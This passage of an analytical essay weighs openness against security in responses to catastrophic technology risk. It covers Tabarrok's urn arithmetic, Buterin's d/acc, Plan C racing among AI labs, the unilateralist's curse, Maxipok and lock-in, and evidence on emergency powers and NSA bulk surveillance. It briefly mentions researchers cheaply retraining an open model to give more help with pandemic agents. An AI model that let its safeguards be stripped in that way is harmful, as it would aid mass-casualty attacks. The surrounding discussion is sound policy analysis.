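Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) applies the optimistic argument to Bostrom's urn. He defines Enlightenment values as political liberty, technological progress, and the belief that liberty promotes progress.

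Tabarrok first supposes that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. The usual case for open knowledge and dispersed power then becomes stronger, because no future invention will wipe out the gains, and the large average benefit of past inventions is a fair guide to later ones. But a record of safe inventions can't show that the hypothesis is false. Tabarrok illustrates this with the writer Nassim Taleb's example of a turkey that grows more confident of the farmer's goodwill with every meal, until the farmer kills it for Thanksgiving.

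The record does set some limits. Tabarrok estimates that humanity has drawn between 220 million and a billion ideas from the urn. For such a long run without a black ball to be more likely than not, each batch of 100,000 ideas must have had at least a 99.97 per cent chance of being safe on the lower count, or 99.993 per cent on the higher one. This sounds reassuring, but the number of draws keeps growing. If inventors produce 3 billion ideas a year by 2200, as he projects, that is 30,000 batches, and the chance of getting through the year at the higher figure would be

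0.99993³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.12

He offers this as an upper limit on the danger, not an estimate, and the true risk per idea could be far lower. Still, the calculation is awkward for anyone who wants more people drawing from the urn.

Tabarrok then supposes that the hypothesis is true, but changes the urn model so that an invention can alter the danger of other inventions. The colours are still random. Cheap vaccines would make an engineered virus much less deadly, and buildings that withstand explosions, or transport that lets people live far apart, would reduce the damage from "easy nukes". He assumes that every black ball has at least one antidote and that a civilisation with all possible technologies would be safe, so that only the order of discovery can be fatal. Since black balls must be extremely rare, he thinks it almost certain that there are enough antidotes for all of them.

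On these assumptions, it helps if many people draw at once. If an urn contains one black ball and its antidote, and humanity draws them one at a time, there is a 50 per cent chance that the black ball comes first. There is no danger if humanity draws both together.

Tabarrok does not work out how much this helps in a larger urn, but the calculation is short. Suppose humanity will discover n technologies in batches of k, and that they include one black ball and one antidote. The chance that both fall in the same batch is (k − 1)/(n − 1). Otherwise either is equally likely to come first, so

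P(black ball first) = ½ × (1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1))

With 100 technologies, drawing ten at a time lowers the risk from 50 per cent only to about 45. Lowering it to 25 per cent would require drawing half of them at once. Broad research is worthwhile for other reasons, but it gives little protection against this risk.

Defences also take time to deploy after they are discovered. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people first. Tabarrok responds by counting something as an antidote only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger when both arrive together. If a virus cost its maker $5 per infection, for instance, the antidote might have to be a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. This definition makes the argument consistent, but it also makes it much harder to believe that every black ball has an antidote. Hundreds of millions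 of harmless inventions are not evidence that it does, because an invention can be harmless without protecting anyone from a dangerous one.

### When speed helps

Tabarrok's other argument concerns time, and it is stronger. Once a dangerous technology exists, people remain exposed until the antidote arrives. If the danger is due in 10 years and the antidote in 50, inventing everything twice as fast moves them to years 5 and 25. The period of exposure shrinks from 40 years to 20. Suppose the risk of catastrophe during that period is 0.5 per cent a year:

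- Waiting 40 years: 1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18.2 per cent
- Waiting 20 years: 1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5 per cent

Nuclear war is roughly this sort of danger. Every year with large arsenals carries some risk, and time alone does not reduce it. Anyone who proposes slowing technology down has to count the extra years of exposure to it.

However, the gain depends on the annual risk staying the same when invention speeds up. If people invent twice as fast and the danger comes from new discoveries, the annual risk may double to 1 per cent. The chance of disaster over twenty years is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, again about 18.2 per cent, so the benefit disappears. Speed also does little against a very large risk. At 50 per cent a year, a civilisation that waited only five years for its antidote would still have a 97 per cent chance of disaster.

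Speed also gives no such gain when the danger lies in a single step that humanity must take anyway. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes these "step risks" from "state risks", which build up for as long as a situation lasts. Suppose that switching on the first superintelligent machine carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. The risk is the same whether people switch it on in 20 years or in 40, unless they use the extra time to make the machine safer, in which case hurrying increases the risk.

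Real choices usually mix the two. If 40 years of exposure at 0.5 per cent a year come before the 10 per cent step, the total risk is about 26 per cent. With 20 years of exposure, it is about 19 per cent. Hurrying therefore reduces the total risk unless it raises the risk of the step itself from 10 per cent to nearly 19 per cent. Someone who thinks AI developers need the extra 20 years to learn how to control their machines could easily believe that hurrying would raise it that much.

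Nielsen fears that superintelligence will speed up discovery much more than defence. Machines might uncover unknown dangers, or black balls in Tabarrok's terms, ten or a hundred times faster than people have. Many of the antidotes would not come any faster, because society often protects itself through things like building codes and vaccination programmes, which depend on institutions that change slowly.

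### The dangers of a protecting government

Tabarrok thinks a world government would raise the total risk, so even someone who cares only about survival would have reason to oppose one. If such a government could reliably prevent disasters, faster invention would be an unnecessary gamble.

He first considers a milder proposal, in which the government blocks only dangerous technologies. He accepts that scientists can sometimes foresee danger and should choose their work accordingly, but thinks officials will often be wrong and their rules imprecise. Overbroad biosafety rules, for example, might delay vaccines as well as weapons. He also expects bans to restrain law-abiding companies more than dangerous states. A ban on enriching uranium with lasers would stop companies such as GE and Hitachi from making reactor fuel, while North Korea carried on. But a lawful industry would also train engineers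 and create suppliers whose skills and parts could reach North Korea, which weakens the example.

He argues against a global surveillance state partly because governments have carried out the killings that come closest to Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. He also argues that a state meant to protect humanity for ever would have to stay in power for ever, so it would regard serious opposition as a threat to everyone's survival. If 15 per cent of people resisted and the state killed them, it would have caused the devastation it existed to prevent.

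Such a state would also have reason to discourage harmless inventions, because new industries create new groups with money and demands. Tabarrok points out that the state's AI monitoring system and the nuclear arsenal it might keep are two of the most dangerous technologies.

Finally, he doubts that a world government would solve the problems it was created for. Governments have the power to impose a national carbon tax, but few have done so, and many subsidise fossil fuels. Farm subsidies survive because each farmer gains a lot while each taxpayer loses little. A world government could spread the cost of such favours over billions of taxpayers, who would have even less reason to notice.

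Most of this is persuasive against one all-powerful surveillance state, but much less so against Deudney's proposal, in which states hold one another's weapons in check and no central body can crush dissent. Tabarrok himself accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons technology, and that moderately more oversight of the riskiest technologies might help.

His two arguments also fit together poorly. If antidotes keep arriving, surveillance would be necessary only until the right ones came, and the state would not have to rule for ever. He would need to show that rulers would refuse to give up such powers, which is likely enough but is a different argument.

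### Building the defences first

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is less willing to speed up every technology. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) stresses how much technology has achieved. On a chart of life expectancy over the past century, even the world wars look small beside the overall rise. He thinks a decade's delay can be extremely harmful, but also that some kinds of technology improve the world far more reliably than others. He does not expect companies pursuing profit to find the best direction automatically.

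Buterin calls his alternative "d/acc". According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. It covers protection against physical attack, disease, computer attacks and misinformation. Bostrom also wants protective technologies to come first, but Buterin cares more about who controls them. He objects to plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it wisely. An air filter that removes viruses fits his programme well, because it protects everyone in the room even if nobody knows who released the viruses.

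Buterin once asked his followers whether a technology too dangerous for everyone to have should be monopolised or delayed by ten years. He ran the poll on three platforms, with three possible monopolists, and in every case they voted overwhelmingly for delay. His followers don't represent the public, but the result is striking because one would expect them to like new technology.

In separate notes, Nielsen praised the essay for managing tensions instead of offering one principle for everything. Like Bostrom, though, Buterin does not solve the problem of paying for the defences. *Which Future?* explains when markets will pay for them. Companies supply safety well when customers bear the harm quickly and can see its cause, which is why airline deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in 50 years. They supply it badly when the harm comes decades later, as with asbestos, or falls on third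 parties, as with pollution. Engineered pandemics are among the harms that markets guard against badly.

Nielsen's model for non-market safety is fire protection, on which the United States was spending over $300 billion a year by 2014. People made fires less dangerous by changing the surroundings, with better materials, alarms and fire codes, rather than by trying to invent a match that could not burn down a house. In a 2025 essay, Nielsen had argued that the main danger of superintelligence is the raw power it gives people, rather than the chance that a machine goes rogue. He therefore thinks an obedient AI would leave most of the problem unsolved, much as a safer match would. But builders follow fire codes largely because the law requires them to. A world with many defences might need less policing of individuals, but it would probably need a good deal of compulsory regulation and public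 money. Private efforts are small so far. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, reported that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First had launched a programme for companies building defensive technology.

Nielsen does not rule out surveillance either. In his 2023 notes, he asked whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would both detect catastrophic threats and protect liberty. Cryptography offers some hints. A company that makes DNA to order could screen an order for dangerous sequences while the order stayed encrypted, and an inspector could confirm that a warhead was genuine without learning its design. Nielsen wants limits built into the design, because a system that relies on a trusted authority fails as soon as that authority does. He says nobody yet knows how to achieve this for surveillance in general.

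He also worries that if the answer to dangerous technology is always more technology, power will move towards the people who can build it. Few advocates of d/acc discuss this concern at length. Free software does little to disperse power if only a few thousand experts understand it.

Buterin has since moved some way towards restriction. In a January 2025 follow-up quoted by Bitcoinist, he wrote that accelerating the good technologies will not be enough if superintelligence could arrive within five years. He proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm. Coinlive describes a second proposal, a worldwide "soft pause" imposed through industrial computing hardware. The pause would restrict only large-scale machines, but it would need more global coordination than a purely decentralised world could supply.

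In November 2026 Buterin welcomed a slower build-up of AI data centres. Frances (2026) reports in *Crypto Bubble Check* that he expects better algorithms to let today's data centres do in four years what bigger ones could do in two. He thinks the extra time would help people strengthen their defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, and that scientific research would slow by much less. This is almost the opposite of Tabarrok's advice to speed up invention generally. Buterin's position makes sense if advanced AI is mainly a step risk and defences can improve while people wait. Both seem more plausible than the idea that every technology will accelerate equally.

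### Racing to keep the world safe

Buterin's latest essay opposes a different way of gaining time. The blogger Scott Alexander had criticised what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view that people who believe their company is recklessly building a technology that could end the world should resign and warn the public. Alexander wants to keep open an option he calls Plan C, in which the companies most concerned about safety would race ahead of the others, pause among themselves just before AI became truly dangerous, and use their lead to make one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before less careful rivals caught up.

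Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this is much the same as an open bid for dominance, since both plans rely on the good side getting the dangerous machine first. Alexander had called honest argument an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin objects that racing for a decisive lead, too, is open to anyone who feels sure of being right. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he fears several laboratories following the plan would see one another as threats and start an arms race. He prefers publicly available models, widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

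However, Plan C is only Alexander's fallback. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Zvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with Alexander but fairly summarises his reasoning, which is that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so people should not wreck the plan they may have to use instead.

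Buterin is right that a plan for the good side to win is useless as a rule for everyone to follow, because every side will think it is the good one. But his alternative needs a fallback too. If a pause fails and publicly available models become good enough to design weapons, distributed defences must already be working. After AI companies and US agencies warned in December 2026 about advances in breaking cryptography, Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that some unexpected AI capabilities might be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead.

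### One mistake among many

Spreading knowledge and power also increases the number of people who can make a fatal mistake. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the general problem the "unilateralist's curse". In one of their examples, scientists looking for an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences or help somebody make a weapon. Most of the group think it too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

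Nobody in the example is malicious. The trouble is that when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that person is especially likely to have misjudged the danger. Suppose ten independent actors each have a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly releasing something harmful. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

With 50 actors, the chance that at least one errs would be about 92 per cent. Better judgement helps, but each of ten actors would have to cut its error rate to about half a per cent to bring that chance back to 5 per cent.

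Defenders of openness can reply that the actors need not decide in isolation. If the same ten people voted, and their errors were independent, the chance that six or more would wrongly favour release would be about 3 in a million. In practice the chance would be much higher, because colleagues read the same papers and want the same prizes, so they tend to make the same errors. Discussion would still help, but secrecy makes it harder. Ten laboratories working in secret still decide separately, and none of them can learn why the others held back. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed for an "open world" among nuclear states partly on the grounds that secrecy creates suspicion.

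The curse can also work in reverse. If ten regulators each have a veto and a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly blocking a useful vaccine, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 40 per cent. This supports Tabarrok's worry about imprecise rules. The two mistakes are not equally bad, though, because scientists cannot take back a published recipe for a virus, while regulators can still approve the vaccine the next year, although people will die in the meantime.

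A single authority making every decision with the same 5 per cent error rate would still have a 40 per cent chance of making at least one mistake over ten separate decisions. If ten independent actors each faced the same ten decisions, there would be a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one of them released something harmful. On these figures the single authority is clearly safer, provided it errs no more often than the others. Popper would doubt that condition, because an authority that nobody may criticise has little chance to discover its mistakes.

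Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should share their reasons, take a vote or defer to the group's view, even when each could act alone. They do not conclude that a world authority must decide, and scientists can adopt the norm without giving anyone new powers. It will not stop a person who ignores it, but those who follow it can still debate almost everything openly and hold back only before the few releases that nobody could reverse. Publishing the weights of a very capable AI model may be one of those, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Nielsen cites an experiment in which researchers spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to give far more help with pandemic agents.

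## Which futures each approach keeps possible

Supporters of both approaches could agree to hold back the few releases that nobody can reverse, because both say they want to keep the future open. Security-centred writers mostly fear extinction or a permanent collapse, which would leave later generations with little or nothing to choose. Openness-centred writers fear that somebody will make the choice for those generations, perhaps while trying to protect them. Even if humanity survives and no ruler fixes its future, competition could push the world somewhere hardly anyone wanted to go.

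### Survival first, decisions later

The core of the security-centred case is that nobody would remain to correct an extinction, whereas a country that adopts a bad constitution can usually replace it. People who disagree about the best society, or have no idea what it would look like, still share a reason to survive long enough to find out.

Bostrom turned the idea into a rule called Maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an OK outcome. An OK outcome is one that avoids existential catastrophe, which includes permanent world tyranny as well as extinction. He meant the rule for people trying to do good impartially. In 2003 he had written that for utilitarians who want the greatest total well-being, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Someone who follows Maxipok ignores the differences between OK outcomes.

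Ord proposed that humanity should first reach existential security, then hold a "long reflection", and only then achieve its potential (quoted in *What is existential security*). MacAskill, who promoted the long reflection alongside Ord, describes it in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) as a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and debate what a good life is. Nobody has to decide beforehand which future to aim for, so a monk and a transhumanist could both support the plan.

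The plan is open to Cremer and Kemp's objection that people cannot protect humanity's potential before defining it. Even preventing a dystopia requires deciding what counts as one. Ord also treats a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp reply that he never explains why agriculture would bring humanity closer to its potential, and that someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not miss it.

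Ord suggests that humanity's potential is the whole set of futures open to it. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Maheshwari observes that this set includes futures full of genocide and mass suffering, which nobody should regret losing. She suggests counting only the good futures. That fixes the definition, but it requires knowing which futures are good, and the long reflection was supposed to answer that question. She also points out that humanity has no procedure for making decisions as a group, which a worldwide reflection would need to reach a conclusion.

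Ord's defenders can answer that the first phase requires agreement only about the worst outcomes. Almost everyone would reject a nuclear winter, as Cremer and Kemp accept. But people who agree about a danger can still disagree about how to prevent it. If governments reached existential security by monitoring everyone permanently, they would already have decided how much privacy people should have, a question meant for the reflection that follows.

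### Technological maturity and the lives it leaves out

Bostrom's account of the future is more specific than Ord's. His 2013 paper lists four kinds of existential catastrophe and defines each in relation to technological maturity. Humanity might die out before reaching it; never reach it, because civilisation collapses permanently, keeps collapsing or levels off; reach it in an irredeemably flawed way; or reach it and then ruin its prospects.

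Cremer and Kemp object that this leaves humanity only two possible futures, technological maturity or catastrophe, so even a fair society that levelled off before reaching maturity would count as a catastrophe. Bostrom also wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might be an existential catastrophe. If so, people who were content to stay human would have given up most of what mattered, however well they lived.

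Cremer and Kemp add that pursuing maturity could also close off futures. Biological enhancement might create a ruling genetic elite, and a race to settle space might lead to war. They also find it ironic that writers who fear lock-in tend to assume that people will inevitably build every powerful technology. If that were true, humanity would already have lost much of its choice.

Part of this criticism depends on ignoring the word "permanent". A society that lived simply for 5,000 years and kept its libraries could still change course, so Bostrom would have no reason to call it a catastrophe. The disagreement is about a society that could never change course or would never choose to.

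Here the critics have a problem as well, because something would have to keep such a society modest. Suppose each generation freely decides whether to go on living simply, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding against it. The arrangement has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations. The chance of its lasting 10,000 generations, or roughly 250,000 years, is

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 20,000. Making it last much longer would probably take an authority that could forbid later generations to develop what they wanted. A permanently low-technology world might therefore be just as locked in as a high-technology one. Still, Cremer and Kemp are right that it should not share a category with extinction. Its people would be alive, and many might be glad of it.

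The phrase "the end of the world" can rest on a similar unstated assumption. Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, ask whose world people expect to end, and contrast white apocalyptic visions with the futures that Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour imagine. Some writers who fear the end of the world may be describing the end of one social order. If global trade and finance collapsed permanently, a banker in London would lose almost everything familiar, while a village that grew its own food might lose much less.

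Some peoples have already seen their world end through conquest and genocide. *Endgame Philosophy* criticises researchers on existential risk for neglecting what scholars have learned about those events. A search of the academic database JSTOR for "genocide" returns 43,926 results, against a little over 100 for "existential risk". These counts measure only the size of each literature, but the research on genocide contains evidence about how societies collapse and what survivors manage to keep. That evidence could help answer whether a future collapse would be permanent.

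*Apocalypse from Below* places Mitchell and Chaudhury among green thinkers who believe that apocalyptic thinking leads to authoritarian and discriminatory policies. It also describes a recent group of political theorists who defend apocalyptic politics. The two groups may disagree less than they seem to, since people whom the present order treats badly can have good reason to want it to end. None of this weakens the case for preventing extinction, because a virus that killed everyone would end their communities along with the present order.

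### A safer world that is worth less

The most developed criticism of Maxipok now comes from people who also care about the very long run. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi imagine that small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time.

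A loss of 5 per cent is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe, so a follower of Maxipok would support the government. MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects of any such measure:

Change in expected value = (change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe × value without the measure) + (new chance of avoiding catastrophe × change in value)

If the future without the government would be worth 100, the sum is

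(1.00 − 0.99) × 100 + 1.00 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

The government makes humanity safer but the future worse. On the same assumptions, the government would be worth having if it removed a risk above 5 per cent. At a risk of 20 per cent it would clearly be the better choice, because the future would be worth 95 with it and only 80 without it. The example therefore refutes a rule but does not settle whether a world government is a good idea.

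The argument also depends heavily on the loss being permanent. If the controls lasted 1,000 years out of a future of a million years, and the value of that future were spread evenly over time, the loss would be only 0.005 per cent and the government's approach would easily be the better choice. MacAskill and Assadi therefore have to show that a political arrangement could last almost indefinitely. Besides the AI-enforced constitutions that Forethought has described elsewhere, they argue that star systems are so far apart that a group holding one might be able to defend it against a much richer attacker, so the first division of territory in space could be permanent. A short-lived regime could also lead to a permanent one. They imagine a dictator who takes power for ten years, uses them to secure another 20, and in that time acquires an AI that can keep the regime in place for ever.

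Maxipok would still be a good guide if nearly every possible future were either very good or almost worthless. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy. One argument for it is that any decent society that survives may drift towards the best one. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid hearing the arguments.

Another argument is that value has an upper limit. If a hundred billion happy and free people lived on a restored Earth and beyond, hardly anyone would swap that future for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction, so it may already be close to the best possible. However, suffering seems to have no such limit, and bad futures could still differ enormously from one another.

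The remaining argument depends on the premise that the best use of matter and energy is perhaps a thousand times better than ordinary good uses, so anything less is worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi do not claim to know whether this is true. They reply that groups with different values may divide space between them, and some may use their share well while others waste theirs. The future as a whole could then have any value between almost nothing and the best possible.

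Readers of a summary that Forethought posted online raised two good objections. One reader pointed out that Bostrom had offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which a few counterexamples cannot refute. The same reader thought that most lock-ins for the worse might destroy more than 90 per cent of the future's value. Those would be existential catastrophes, so people who followed Maxipok would try to prevent them anyway. The other objection was that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision-making procedures to make permanent.

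The second objection is more serious, because anyone who tries to improve the world's permanent values will look like a rival to everyone else. Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals avoid this problem by delaying the decision. For example, major treaties could lapse unless governments renewed them, and states could temporarily ban claims to territory in space. Rivals could accept such measures even if they disagreed about almost everything else.

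MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will achieve 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would raise the expected value from 0.08 to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, with the chance of survival unchanged, would raise it from 0.08 to 0.80, a gain of 0.72. On these figures, the gain from improving the future is 36 times the gain from ensuring survival.

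This argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that a surviving civilisation would achieve only 10 per cent of the best feasible value. If it would achieve 90 per cent, making survival certain would gain 0.18 and perfecting the future only 0.08. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people who think catastrophe very likely, and that it is much less clear how anyone could improve the far future. Commenting on the essay online, Ben West noted that giving legal rights to digital beings might protect them from harm but could immediately leave humans outnumbered and powerless. By comparison, preventing extinction often looks like one of the more reliable ways to help.

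MacAskill has moved towards Cremer and Kemp on lock-in, but not on modest futures. He thinks a world that most people would call a utopia could still miss almost all of the possible value. By that measure, a contented society that stayed on Earth would score close to zero. Cremer and Kemp objected to much the same verdict in Bostrom.

MacAskill's practical aim is easier for both sides to accept. He wants humanity to head for a "viatopia", a halfway stage from which society could reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that would be. He compares humanity to a teenager who has no career in mind but knows that a good education will keep options open. In Forethought's essay he contrasts this aim with utopianism, which has a bad record, and with Popper's method of fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks Popper's method would give too little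 guidance if superintelligent AI brought many huge problems at once.

A viatopia would probably have very low catastrophic risk, wide knowledge, many moral views that people still take seriously, and careful public decisions. The long reflection is one version of it. Bostrom and Popper would both like this list, partly because it doesn't include how to reach such a state. MacAskill also wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. To be that stable, an open society would need lasting protection against people who wanted to close it, and whoever provided that protection would hold a good deal of power.

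### When nobody chooses

The dangers discussed so far come from an accident or from somebody with too much power. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers a danger that might arise without either. In what he calls an "evolutionary future", competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they could support larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi answers that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one decided on it.

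Something similar could happen to digital minds, if people create them. Owners might copy the hardest-working ones and modify them to work harder still, until the world's main inhabitants cared about little besides their jobs. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, these minds might lose consciousness because it did not help them compete. Among settlers in space, those who wanted only to spread might likewise crowd out those who wanted anything else.

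Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, calls the possible loss "value erosion", meaning that competition permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. An evolutionary future need not involve value erosion. The modern world is largely a product of competition and contains many things people value, including much that farming made possible. But succeeding in competition is different from being good, and Assadi sees no reason to expect the two always to coincide.

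He thinks any of three conditions could let people choose instead. A world government could ban practices that help their users compete but harm everyone in the long run. States could coordinate without one, as fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did in the 1970s by drawing lots for numbered fishing spots and moving along one spot each day. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its rivals. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers did not yet have ships that could reach them.

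If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who put these at 60, 50 and 50 per cent must accept at least a 15 per cent chance, if humanity does not die out or lose control to AI first. Getting that minimum below 1 per cent takes a lot of confidence. Someone who thought each condition 80 per cent likely to hold, even if the others failed, would get 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent.

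Supporters of dispersed power want many independent groups so that no one can impose a single future, but those groups may end up copying whichever of them competes best. This is also a problem for security-centred writers, because the most obvious remedy is a world government, which could become tyrannical. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time that life on Earth may have left. Assadi thinks coordination between states may be more promising.

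Coordination would need ways to detect cheating, and these can fail. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked innocent but secretly favoured one side. The winning program accepted an object containing very little nuclear material as a real weapon, so a country could have used it to claim credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.

One ancient example is weak evidence about the next million years, and Stone Age people had no way to meet and agree on a different path. Modern states do, and many restrict nuclear power even though cheap energy would help them compete. Assadi replies that present conditions may be unusual. Most people now live well above subsistence, and technology changes too fast for competition to weed out every disadvantageous custom. Both conditions could end if growth stopped. He also concedes that if competition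 shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to restrain competition may not achieve much.

### How long it is worth waiting

A simple example brings these dangers together. Suppose humanity must make one permanent choice, such as what goals to give the AI systems that will run the world. If people choose now, they have a 60 per cent chance of choosing well. If they wait and think, the chance rises to 80 per cent, but they may die out first. Calling that risk r, waiting is better only if

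0.8 × (1 − r) > 0.6

so r must be below 25 per cent.

If the risk of extinction is one in six per century, which is Ord's estimate for all existential risk, people could wait one century but not two, because the risk over two centuries is about 31 per cent. If they first cut the risk to 1 in 1,000 per century, they could wait more than 28,000 years. This is the best argument for reducing risk first, as Ord proposes. Safety gives people time to think, so somebody who mainly wants to keep the future open has a strong reason to care about it.

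The example gives a bad choice the same value as extinction, which is zero. If a bad choice would instead produce a future half as good as the right one, choosing now would be worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8, and a completed wait would be worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. Waiting would then be better only if the risk of extinction were below about 11 per cent. If a bad choice led to a world of suffering worse than extinction, with a value of −0.5, waiting would be better as long as the risk were below about 43 per cent. The two sides can therefore agree about the risk and still disagree about waiting, because they differ about how bad a locked-in mistake would be.

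The example also assumes that nobody else makes the choice in the meantime. With a 10 per cent risk of extinction, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is better than choosing now. But if there is also a 20 per cent chance that, where humanity survives, competition or one ambitious government settles the matter badly during the delay, the value of waiting falls to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.58. Choosing now is then slightly better. Somebody would have to stop others from choosing during the delay, and a government strong enough to do that could also make the choice itself.

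The 80 per cent figure is based on the assumption that reflection improves people's judgement. Reflection might not do so if rulers controlled what people heard or if each generation grew more attached to what it already had. People would also have to agree on what a good choice was before anyone could say that the odds had improved.

Real decisions usually involve several choices, some much safer to postpone than others. States could put off dividing up other star systems for 50 years at almost no risk to anyone, but delaying a defence against engineered viruses that long to debate who should control it could be fatal.

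## Whether emergency powers and surveillance protect people or entrench rulers

A society that builds a defence before deciding who controls it is betting that it can correct abuses later. Nobody has tried Bostrom's preventive powers against a threat to all humanity, but governments have used emergency rule against floods, epidemics and gangs, watched whole populations for signs of terrorism, and guarded nuclear weapons for 80 years. Their experience gives some idea of how well such powers work and how willingly rulers give them up.

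### Emergency powers and disaster deaths

Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters as evidence that emergency powers make a crisis worse. Its main finding is that more people die where the constitution gives the executive more advantages in an emergency, as Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) restate in *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*.

The two researchers used up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, and counted only disasters that affected at least one person in a thousand. They scored each constitution on six features, three covering how easily a government can declare an emergency and three covering the powers it gains by doing so, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. They compared deaths, allowing for the number of people affected, national income, population and the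 form of government.

The powers a government gained by declaring an emergency affected the number of deaths, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect. How easily the government could declare an emergency made no clear difference to deaths overall. In serious disasters, stronger powers also went with more abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment.

Cremer and Kemp say the study counted the provisions an executive "used", but it scored those available on paper. The results did not differ significantly between governments that had declared an emergency and those that had not. This makes it harder to blame the powers themselves, because if suspending rights killed people, the effect should be larger where governments suspended them. Countries with sweeping emergency provisions may also have worse hospitals or more corrupt officials. Still, the study found no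 sign that the extra powers saved lives.

The finding probably applies better to a pandemic than to a terrorist with a virus. Heavy-handed governments can lose the public's help, as Kemp warned. Police looking for a secret laboratory need tips from the public, but they depend on its help less than rescuers do after a flood.

### What bulk surveillance found

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of nearly all calls that certain American telephone companies handled. The records included the numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. An analyst could start from a number that an official reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, then retrieve its contacts, their contacts, and those contacts' contacts. If every number had 40 different contacts, one search would reach about 65,000 numbers.

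The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent federal body with access to classified files, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The records mostly supplied extra leads about known suspects or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. Two later members recall in *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze* that the board split three to two on key findings about the programme's value.

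New America's *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* reached a similar conclusion from public records on 225 people charged in the United States with terrorism inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups. The NSA's bulk telephone records helped to start at most 1.8 per cent of the cases, or about four. Surveillance of foreigners abroad under a different law played a role in 4.4 per cent. Informants, tips and other traditional methods started most of the investigations.

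A critique in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called this study "fatally flawed". It does have gaps. The researchers could not tell what started 28 per cent of the cases, and because the study covered only people charged in American courts, it misses any plot that surveillance deterred or that agencies broke up abroad.

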